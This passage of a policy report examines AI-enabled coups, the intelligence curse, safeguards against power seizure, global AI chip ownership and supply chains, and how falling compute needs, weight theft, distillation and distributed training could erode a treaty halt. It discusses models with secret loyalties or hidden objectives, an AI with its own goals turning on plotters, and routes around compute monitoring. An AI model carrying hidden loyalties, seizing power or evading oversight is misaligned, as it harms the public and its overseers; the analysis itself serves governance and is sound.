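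These advantages would reinforce each other. An executive with an obedient AI workforce could use it to insert secret loyalties, and a president with the best AI adviser could ask it which military systems would support a coup. A leader might not need robots, because cheap AI labor could help a government watch its opponents and enforce neglected laws only against them. Plotters have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions because other units did not intervene. Someone who controlled the AI adviser that most officers consulted could discourage them from intervening by telling them all that the coup had already succeeded.

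### How convincing the coup scenarios are

Davidson and colleagues describe ways a coup could happen but give no overall probability. A company would struggle to build an army in secret, because factories need land, power and materials. Davidson and colleagues also think it more plausible that a company would openly build a huge industrial base that it could later convert to make weapons. Surveillance and selective law enforcement need no robots and extend what governments already do, so they are a more immediate danger.

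Plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters could not easily use people to control the AI, so a system with its own goals could seize power more easily. Davidson and colleagues agree that such a coup might succeed only until the AI turned on the plotters.

The coup argument is strongest against confinement, because the army would depend on a single project for all its AI and no outsider could check that AI for secret loyalties. The argument agrees with Forethought's case against a single Western project but adds no independent support, because Davidson works at Forethought (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025) and he and Hadshar also wrote that case.

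An early enough halt would prevent such coups, because nobody would have the necessary systems. Someone who fears an AI-enabled coup could therefore support a halt and oppose confinement. Governments would still have to give inspectors considerable power over chips and researchers, but that is less dangerous than giving one group superhuman AI.

Limits on access could help or harm. A company that keeps a hacking model from the public also keeps it from criminals, but the company's own executives still have access to it.

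### A government that no longer needs its taxpayers

Leaders could also stop caring about the public without breaking any law. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a country with AGI to one that lives on oil. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. The paper attributes this mainly to incentives. A government that taxes its people's work has reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts because these make people more productive, but a government that sells oil has less reason to, since it needs only to get the oil to port.

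If AI did most of the work, governments would depend more on taxing AI companies and other businesses. In 2022 corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of state revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see a shift toward the oil states' figures as a sign that the intelligence curse was beginning. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse, because an oil state still needs some workers and soldiers, and its oil will run out.

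Oil states have varied widely in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 per person, and both had long-ruling autocrats. Oman reduced child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research attributing welfare spending in most Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt. AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear.

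Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine conclude that a country can escape the curse if its institutions are strong enough to control the new wealth, or if its economy still depends on people.

A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The reader also doubts that AI would stop improving at the point where it can do every job but is not yet dangerous.

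Oil also stays in the ground until its owner wants to sell it, whereas an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead. If several companies sold similar systems, competition would lower prices and customers would get much of the benefit. Governments would then collect less from AI companies, though owners of scarce chips and power plants might still earn large profits.

Competition would not make people's work valuable again. If an AI can do someone's job for a dollar an hour, publishing its weights won't help that person earn more. Open weights could give people control over the AI they use, but those people would still need an income.

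Voters in a democracy could still tax the owners of AI and fund schools because they wanted their children to learn, even if education brought the government no extra revenue. But Davidson and colleagues worry that governments with plenty of money from AI would become less accountable, which would make a coup easier. They cite Drago's work on this point, so the two papers partly share an argument.

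### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Davidson and colleagues want governments to avoid concentrating AI development in a single project unless they need to do so to reduce other dangers. If several companies had similarly capable models, they could check each other's systems for secret loyalties, and the army could buy from more than one. These safeguards would work poorly if all the suppliers used the same company's model to develop their products. Rising costs could also reduce the number of companies, whatever governments preferred.

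Developers would publish a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. It would require the model to obey the law and refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty. But the law may be unclear when it matters most, for instance if a president and a court accuse each other of breaking it. A model may also fail to distinguish sabotage from honest research, because scientists who study secret loyalties have to create some. Publishing a specification also doesn't prove that the model follows it.

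Independent auditors would therefore test the models. In an experiment the paper cites, teams with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the data, the code and the history of changes to it. Companies may refuse this access, and auditors whose own AI tools are much weaker than the developer's may miss a well-hidden loyalty.

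Senior executives pose the greatest threat, so security has to work even against them. Different teams would handle different stages of training, several people would review the code, and a digital fingerprint of the finished weights would reveal later tampering. But two conspirators could still approve each other's code. These measures would also slow research, so a company racing its competitors would be tempted to drop them.

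The proposals on access try to avoid both a single owner and unrestricted release. A coup is most likely if only one group has a dangerous capability, but releasing it to everyone carries the greatest risk that terrorists will obtain it. Davidson and colleagues would therefore decide access separately for each capability.

| Capability | Who would have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | A limited group, with oversight by several government bodies |
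| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then more users |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Planning strategy | Usually the public; if that is too risky, employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

A company that sells access to a model can try to enforce these distinctions by refusing some requests. Open weights make this much harder, because users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Shared access is therefore a compromise that would disappoint defenders of open weights, since someone would still have to decide which users to trust.

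A powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that some potential coup leaders would act only if an easy opportunity arose, so even imperfect safeguards could deter them. They also point out that a government can't change a company's terms of service on its own.

The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much pressure a government can put on an AI company to change its restrictions. Having several suppliers protects an army from one company's secret loyalties, but it also lets a government replace a company that insists on restrictions with one that doesn't.

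## How few places have the resources

Governments can control AI through chips only if few organizations have them. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter, or the equivalent of five million H100 chips. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent.

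Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so these are estimates. Epoch AI starts from the revenue of chip sellers such as Nvidia and divides the chips among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' research and news reports. It then simulates many plausible combinations of figures and reports the median. Epoch acknowledges that chips enter the data when the seller books the revenue, which may be months before a data center switches them on, and that smuggled chips don't count toward China's share. It also acknowledges that an H100-equivalent reflects only a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

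### Owners, users and locations

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent the rest from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts those chips as the cloud companies' property. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates the five leading developers' chip use for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
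|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converted this capacity into a number of chips by estimating which chip models OpenAI was using. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other work. The estimates could easily be wrong in placing OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind.

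The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating worldwide, so the leading developers used less than 40 percent of the total. Google rents out roughly half of its AI computing power or uses it to serve cloud customers. Google and Meta also use large numbers of chips to choose advertisements and posts, and the algorithms behind an Instagram feed are now large transformers. Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and researchers in fields such as biology and robotics use much of the rest.

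A government that watched only the five leading developers would therefore miss most of the world's AI chips. Some owners of those other chips have clusters large enough to train a frontier model. But the leading developers' share may grow. In an illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples, which gives them about 80 percent within five years. Epoch notes that growth at that rate would soon require extraordinary spending.

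According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. The American share is close to the hyperscalers' 71 percent only by coincidence, since hyperscalers also build data centers abroad and other American companies own chips too. Smuggling may explain part of the difference between the 10 percent in China and the 5 percent that China owns. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share of ownership to 8 or 9 percent.

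*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older inventory of known clusters, found that the United States had about 75 percent of total performance and China had 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such figures for China are lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself among the data center's users. If a regulator licensed the owner rather than the users, SpaceXAI would have a say in whether a competitor could train its next model. But all these companies are American, so the U.S. government could regulate any of them.

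The second, Stargate UAE, is under construction in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 owns it, OpenAI will use it, and Epoch AI expects it to hold about two million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. The American government could give orders to OpenAI and refuse export licenses for more chips, but only the Emirati government could send inspectors into the building without anyone's permission. When a Chinese company rents chips in a third country, those chips count toward neither China's share by ownership nor its share by location.

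### The firms along the supply chain

An AI chip has three main components. The processor, or logic die, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory, made by stacking memory chips, feeds data to the processor. Advanced packaging joins the two with thousands of tiny connections. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, the leading American designs use processors and packaging from TSMC.

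| Step | Main firms | What would loosen the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the finest patterns | ASML | A working Chinese alternative, or ways to get finer patterns from older machines |
| Making advanced processors | TSMC; far behind it, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC | New factories outside Taiwan, or processors diverted from phones and other products |
| Packaging | TSMC | More packaging lines |
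| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; China's CXMT and XMC are starting production | New memory factories, or chips that need less of this memory |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei in China | More companies designing their own chips |

ASML has a monopoly only on the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The company sold 327 lithography systems of all types in 2025, including refurbished ones, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Its customers include TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. A third of its machines went to China, down from 41 percent the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. These were for older production lines, but Chinese factories can use such machines to print finer patterns by exposing each layer several times. This slows production,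 raises costs and produces more faulty chips.

TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors and China about 1 percent, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a commercial briefing whose figures are best read as approximate. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processors. Packaging and memory, rather than processors, therefore limited the production of AI chips. TSMC could make many more AI processors by making fewer for phones and laptops, but they would be of little use without more memory and packaging.

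Memory is the most expensive component of AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that its share of spending on components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and the end of 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on new factories by 2030, which should ease the shortage for their customers but not for any country they are not allowed to sell to.

Chip design is the least secure place to impose a restriction. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, but Google and Amazon design their own. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's chips doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to two million H100-equivalents. However, a new designer still needs TSMC and one of the memory makers, so it can't bypass the earlier steps.

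No single government controls all these firms. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Nvidia and Micron are American. The United States has considerable influence over the other three governments, but a lasting restriction on chips would need them to at least tolerate it, and their companies would lose sales each time it became stricter.

### How far behind Huawei is

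China is relying mainly on Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, to escape these bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. At the ends of Epoch's intervals most favorable to Huawei, the share would be 6 percent.

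Much of Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Epoch estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory, which limits what they can do well. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could remain around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

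Processors are the other constraint. American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, and Epoch doubts that a Chinese version will be ready before 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking two layers of circuits, but its first stacked AI chip is not due until 2030, and Nvidia expects to ship its own in 2028.

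Smuggling more memory wouldn't be enough for China to catch up. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still make only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. The US government could narrow the gap much faster by allowing sales of finished chips. Exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls.

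Comparisons with Nvidia can make China's capacity look smaller than it is, because Nvidia's output is growing so quickly. If Chinese memory production grows about eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, which Epoch considers optimistic, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but close to all the AI computing power operating in the world at the end of 2025. If building AGI takes no more chips than American companies have today, export controls may delay China by several years but not stop it permanently.

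Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* bases its estimates for Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, on satellite photographs, cooling equipment, company statements and the chips available at the time. Analysts treated a building as operating when, for example, they could see the fans on its cooling towers turning.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
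| Electricity for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | About $79,000 | About $32,000 |

Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Per unit of computing power, Horinger's construction cost and electricity use are both about two and a half times as high. A wealthy state could accept those costs, so the main obstacle is the supply of Huawei chips.

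China can also do better than Horinger. Epoch AI credits Alibaba's site at Zhangbei with about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, and expects the site described in its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* to reach 123,000 by the end of the year. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, DeepSeek is planning a one-gigawatt data center with Huawei chips, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. If the data center had about as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger, it would hold roughly 400,000 H100-equivalents.

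### The chips for one large training run

The largest training run for which Epoch had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Repeating it in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100 chips. This assumes that each chip averages 40 percent of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate, one chip would perform about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

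At the same efficiency, other clusters would take more or less time.

| Data center | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Google Papillion (largest known in August 2024) | 80,000 | 181 |
| Huawei Horinger (August 2026) | 81,000 | 179 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei (January 2026) | 130,000 | 111 |
| Colossus 1 (February 2025) | 200,000 | 72 |
| Colossus 2 (summer 2026) | 1,112,000 | 13 |

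In February 2025, Colossus 1 was the only site in Epoch's data with more than 145,000 H100-equivalents. By autumn 2026 there were about two dozen, nearly all of them owned by American companies. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. A regulator listing the places capable of a training run on that scale would also have had to consider developers that combined several smaller sites.

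The figure of 145,000 could be too high or too low. An H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here, so a developer that managed to train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same efficiency would need about half as many chips. But the figure covers only the final run. Epoch found in earlier work that most of the computing power OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research. A newcomer with just enough chips for one run would have to choose its methods with few experiments and would need the run to succeed the first time.

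Chinese clusters may also perform worse than their size suggests. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Software can improve quickly with use, though, and American export controls have given Chinese developers a strong reason to work on it.

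The example is a poor guide to the newest models, which may have required several times as much compute. Epoch has had limited data on the training of closed models since early 2025, and there appears to be no public estimate for those released in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The calculation shows what it would take to repeat a frontier run of 2025. Nobody knows whether AGI would need more compute than that, or how much more.

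### Money, electricity and skilled staff

A data center with 145,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $4.7 billion at Colossus 2's cost per unit of computing power and about $11.4 billion at Horinger's. Dozens of governments could find either sum if they considered the project vital. Keeping up with the leaders is much more expensive. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, and Epoch expects worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading system of 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts if trends continue.

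Chinese companies can't finance as much of this from sales. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese government could pay the difference, but a company in a smaller country would need a government or foreign investors willing to lose money for years.

Electricity limits the largest sites more than it limits a single run. The example would need about 120 megawatts for its computing equipment with Nvidia chips, or about 300 with Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that cooling and other needs add roughly 30 percent, and that one gigawatt could serve about a million American homes. Even the Huawei version would use no more power than 400,000 homes. An owner in a hurry can also generate its own power. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025,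 installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and had about 278,000 H100-equivalents running by October. A government that can overrule local objections could probably move as fast if it could obtain the turbines.

There is much less evidence about skilled staff. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, even though it already had plenty of money and chips, which suggests that those are not enough to reach the frontier. The MIRI researchers' estimate that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development suggests the same. But skilled people can move, others can learn, and China already has experienced developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. A small state without such companies might find it harder to recruit a team than to pay for a data center.

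Chips are the tightest limit for a state that suppliers refuse to sell to. Even with plenty of money, it could not quickly replace TSMC, ASML and the memory makers, and it would fall further behind each year it was cut off. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a country that received no new chips that year would have lost two-thirds of its share.

Chinese companies, by contrast, already legally owned more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about seven times as many as the example requires, though not all in one place. An embargo that began now would limit how many experiments Chinese developers could run and how many customers they could serve, but it could not prevent a determined Chinese government from gathering enough chips for one training run on the scale of those in 2025.

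## How fast the barrier to building AGI falls

A frontier training run in 2025 needed about 145,000 H100 chips for 100 days, but developers keep finding methods that achieve the same result with fewer chips. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. A cluster too small for anyone to monitor today could eventually train a model that only the largest companies could train in 2025. A group that can copy a finished model doesn't need to wait for better methods.

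### What the estimates measure

These savings, or gains in algorithmic efficiency, can come from better model designs, better training procedures or better data.

The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected more than 200 results showing how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the text in two standard collections. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, slightly less than a threefold reduction a year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and not the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. That later training has produced many of the gains since 2023.

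Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured a wider range of abilities. Models master most benchmarks within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. The researchers therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and that its score rises along an S-shaped curve as it improves. They then chose the capability and difficulty values that best fit 1,324 known scores. They compared equally capable models from different dates to estimate how much compute developers have saved. By their main method, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, while two alternative methods give tenfold and twentyfold.

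The highest figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. At each level, he drew a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. The lines implied that the compute needed to reach a level fell by a factor of between 2 and about 30,000 a year. The median factor was 16, and an average using his own weights for the levels was about 60. He forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

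A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Elon Musk's Grok 3, made their successors look efficient. Scher removed both. The average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Two other objections still apply, which are that developers increasingly tune models for benchmarks and that models that reason at length need less training compute partly because they use more when they run. Even so, the commenter forecast that within a year somebody would match a leading DeepSeek model with about a thirteenth of its training compute.

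Scher measured what he calls catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much the best models would improve through better methods if compute stayed the same. It is harder to measure, because nobody knows how an old method would have performed with far more compute than it was given. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress, since followers know the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's output.

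Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 study and the benchmark paper, reviews the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and calls it "pretty shoddy". For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that saving were repeated every month for a year, the same performance would take 244 million times less compute. Ho also acknowledges that one of his papers wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which may have greatly exaggerated how fast training efficiency grows. His best guess is that it grows 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a more cautious range of 2 to 6.

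### From 145,000 chips to a few dozen

The table applies four of these rates to the 2025 run, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The last column shows when a run could reach the same capability with less than 10^24 FLOP, the threshold above which the draft treaty bans training.

| Yearly saving | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after five years | Time until the run takes less than 10^24 FLOP |
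|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 16,000 | 600 | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 4,000 | 19 | 3.5 years |
| 10 times | 1,450 | 1 or 2 | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 40 | Less than 1 | 1.5 years |

At three times a year, the run would still need a cluster far above the treaty's 16-chip limit after five years, but at six times it would almost fit within the limit. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, and concludes that governments must either monitor a growing share of the world's chips or start with a very large one. At Colossus 2's cost per chip, 600 H100-equivalents would cost $19 million today and about $5 million after five years of this improvement.

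A model right at the draft treaty's limit would take about four years to fall into the unregulated range at the treaty's assumed threefold rate, or a year and a half at Scher's later estimate of twentyfold.

These projections assume that the savings continue at the same rate for years, which is especially uncertain for the figure of 60 because some of Scher's lines cover only a few months. They also assume that a small group would have good data, enough chips for experiments, and knowledge of the best methods, even though companies keep many of their methods secret. Forty H100s might not have enough memory. Together they hold about 3.2 terabytes, and training takes several times as much memory as the finished weights, so the group would need a much smaller model than today's largest.

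The figures in the table are for the capability of a 2025 frontier model, which may be well short of AGI. If AGI needed a thousand times as much compute, the five-year figures would apply to it about six years later at a rate of three times a year, or about four years later at six times a year.

### Whether the savings reach small developers

Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023. They trained small models and changed one component at a time. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than half, and all of them together cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with the LSTM, the design that preceded the transformer. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested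 brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

Comparing models of different sizes revealed much of the missing gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about sixfold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending this trend to the frontier training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. But at 10^16 FLOP, better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold saving over the decade, less than better hardware did.

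This result depends on extrapolating from the LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 FLOP, to budgets about 100,000 times as large. The researchers also didn't directly test better data or cover the later stages of training.

Scale matters less for the worked example than it may seem, because even 40 chips would perform about 1.4 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. That is ten times the compute of the 2023 runs in the study, so a group with 40 chips could use most of the methods that work best at large scale.

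The stronger implication is that a halt that bans larger runs would also slow progress in efficiency, if rising compute produced much of that progress in the past. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute could have this effect. A training threshold would then last longer than the table suggests. Researchers would also find it harder to recognize good ideas, because a method that looks mediocre in a small test may be excellent in a large one.

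Gains from better data might not slow down in the same way. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) paired published training recipes with public text collections, both from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better text collections cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the 145,000-chip run would still need about 15,000 chips after five years.

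Patel and Han warn that their experiments are tiny and that careful filtering may help large models less, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. But a researcher can test a new filtering method with many small runs, all of which a training threshold would allow. This has a limit because most of the collections Patel and Han tested are selections from the same stock of web pages.

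### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

Cheaper training helps the largest developers as well as small ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which makes a given capability cheaper, from a performance effect, which lets a developer train a better model on the same budget. As an example of the access effect, training a model to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

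Suppose a leading company has a hundred times as much compute as a small rival, and efficiency triples every year for both. After a little over four years, the rival can train a model as good as the leader's best model at the start. By then the leader can also do a hundred times as much with its own chips, so its relative lead is unchanged. In practice, leaders have also kept buying more chips. The International AI Safety Report estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

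The access effect matters most for a halt, which fails once any group can afford to build AI that reaches a fixed level of danger. The performance effect matters most for a monopoly, because its owner only needs to stay ahead of everyone else. A monopoly on the best AI could therefore last for years after a halt would have failed.

The owner's advantage would shrink if extra ability stopped being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits. It passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so later improvements hardly mattered. Similarly, a group that could design a deadly pathogen would be dangerous even if a company had a far better model. The company could use its lead to prepare defenses, though Pilz and colleagues warn that this may be difficult in biology.

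During a halt, the leader gives up the performance effect, in which more efficient methods make its own systems more capable. Violators keep the access effect, in which a given capability takes less compute to reach over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries. In its example, the follower starts six months behind but would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these help less as the gap narrows.

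Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause and that compute doubles every six months. After two years, a follower that secretly resumed development could catch up in under six months, leaving the other country much less time to notice and respond. At Gan's assumed monitoring costs, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. The numbers are illustrative, and a treaty that also limited chip production would give both sides more time.

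### Getting a model without training it

The easiest way to get a capable model is to download one. Publishing a model's weights immediately cuts the number of chips someone needs from thousands to a handful. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six months of progress cuts that number by less than half. The lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones can therefore matter more than algorithmic efficiency.

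The lag can be short. Ho notes in the Epoch AI review that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Small open models have also improved quickly. Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, scored 25 on Scher's index in July 2024, and about a year later EXAONE 4.0 matched it with 1.2 billion. Tuning for benchmarks may explain part of this result, and the commenter who discussed it with Scher found the small model's score puzzling.

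However, an open-weight release requires a developer that can afford to train the model and is willing to give it away. A government could forbid its own companies to release model weights, though other governments would have to do the same for the ban to work.

Distillation can narrow the lag. A developer trains a small model, called the student, on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. The student learns from worked answers and needs far less compute than the teacher did. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capability of a language model called BERT and took 3 percent of the compute to train. Estimates of catch-up are so high partly because they usually count the student's compute and ignore the teacher's.

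Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce, but it doesn't give anyone a more capable model to copy. If governments halted development before anybody built AGI, there would be no AGI to distill. Confinement is more vulnerable, because if a permitted project sold access to its model, customers could train copies on the model's answers. The project could limit how much each customer used, but rivals could open many accounts.

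A thief who takes the weights gets the model itself rather than an approximation. Sending a one-terabyte model over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours, and Barnett cites research on compressing weights, which would make the theft quicker. Developers have to guard against their own staff as well as outsiders. Under a treaty, inspectors would also have to guard against the developer, which might secretly copy a model it had promised to lock away, and could do so much more easily than a foreign spy. Even a tamper-proof log of the training run might not record a copy made by reading signals that leak from the hardware.

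### Training across many small clusters

Distributed training could let a developer train a model across several sites instead of in one large building, though it doesn't reduce the total compute the model needs. Chips in an ordinary training run exchange data constantly over very fast connections. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine what their copies have learned. Because the sites communicate less often, slower connections are enough. Researchers at frontier companies keep publishing improvements, such as *Decoupled DiLoCo* in 2026, and smaller groups are working on the same problem.

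Barnett considers distributed training one of the main ways to build a dangerous model on unmonitored clusters, but says the methods have not yet achieved this. Repeating the 145,000-chip run today would take about 9,000 clusters of 16 chips, the most the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. If the computing needed fell to a third each year, it would take 37 clusters after five years. A criminal organization or a small state would struggle to set up 9,000 hidden sites but might manage 37. Both figures would be higher if they included the efficiency lost to slow connections.

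Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters so that a large model wouldn't fit. They could also lower the 16-chip limit, but then inspectors would have to visit many more people. Internet providers could look for suspicious patterns in the data that sites exchange, though Barnett warns that a skilled adversary might evade this.

### *The Closing Window*

Barnett thinks fifteen developments, including better methods, copied weights and distributed training, could leave governments unable to stop AI development. *The Closing Window* sorts these developments into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

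| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
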